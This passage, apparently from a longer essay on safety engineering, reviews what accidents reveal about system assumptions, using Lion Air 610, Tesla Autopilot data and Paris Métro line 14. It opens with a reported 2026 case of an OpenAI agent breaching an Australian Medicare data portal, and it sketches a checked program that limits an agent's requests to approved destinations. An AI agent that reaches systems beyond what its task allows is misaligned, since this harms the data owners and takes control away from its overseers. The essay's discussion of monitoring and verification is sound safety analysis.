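In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

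People who give an agent a task usually assume that it will use only the systems the task requires. As with the rule for approving risky actions, an engineer can leave out the language model and check only the program that carries out its requests:

AG (request sent ⇒ destination approved)

This holds if the program blocks every other destination. The proof covers only requests that pass through the program, and it doesn't cover what the agent does at an approved site. The program can also act as a monitor and refuse a request before sending it.

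The delay of about three months includes both the time OpenAI took to discover the breach and the time it took to report it. Better monitoring shortens only the time to discovery. The total delay matters to the portal's owner because the government could not use OpenAI's information to investigate the breach or warn anyone until September.

### What accidents cannot establish

One accident can refute an assumption, just as one counterexample refutes an "always" property. Lion Air 610 showed that not every crew would trim correctly. But a single accident gives very little information about how often an assumption fails. The 737 MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours when Lion Air 610 crashed. If crashes happen at a constant rate, a first crash at that point is compatible, at 95% confidence, with rates from one crash per 135,000 hours to one per 20 million.

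Investigators also mostly study flights that end badly. The crew that landed the Lion Air aircraft safely the day before it crashed reported the airspeed and altitude alerts, but not the shaking control column or that they had cut the power to the stabilizer. The airline treated the flight as routine. Had the next crew also landed safely, probably nobody outside the airline would have heard of either flight. Of the three crews known to have faced a false MCAS activation before the model was grounded, one landed safely. These three flights can't be used to estimate how often crews fail, since investigators examined the safe flight only because of the crashes.

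Hindsight makes modelling look easier than it is. The models in this section have only a few variables because we know from the accident reports which ones matter. An engineer who starts with 200 candidates can choose five in 2.5 billion ways. Engineers don't choose at random, and in Boeing's case people had noticed the right variables. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that an employee authorised to act for the federal regulator raised concerns in 2016 about repeated activations and faulty sensor data. Boeing's pilots also discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected crews to trim each time.

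Known accidents also influence which failures researchers look for. Bolton and colleagues begin their review with a list of disasters that includes the Royal Majesty and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A fairer test would give modellers only documents written before an accident, include similar systems that never had one, and count false alarms as well as failures found. Rushby's discovery of new flaws in the proposed MD-88 repair comes closer to such a test than any of the reconstructions here.

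For cars, even the number of crashes is uncertain. NHTSA noted that Tesla learns mainly of crashes severe enough to set off devices such as airbags, and that airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. Calculating a crash rate would also require the miles driven with Autopilot on each type of road. For AI agents, the equivalent of those miles is the number of tasks they carried out with similar access.

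Records of successes have the opposite bias. A list of pilots saved by Auto GCAS leaves out unnecessary activations and relies on someone's judgement that each aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but harder when the pilot might have pulled up a moment later.

Investigators rarely study systems that work as intended. Driverless trains have run on line 14 of the Paris Métro since 1998, using safety software that engineers proved correct with a theorem prover. The developers reported that later testing found no errors in the proved software. The line also has doors along the platform edge, so safety depends much less on passengers choosing to stay off the track. The line's good record is therefore evidence for the whole design, and doesn't show how much the proof and the doors each contributed.
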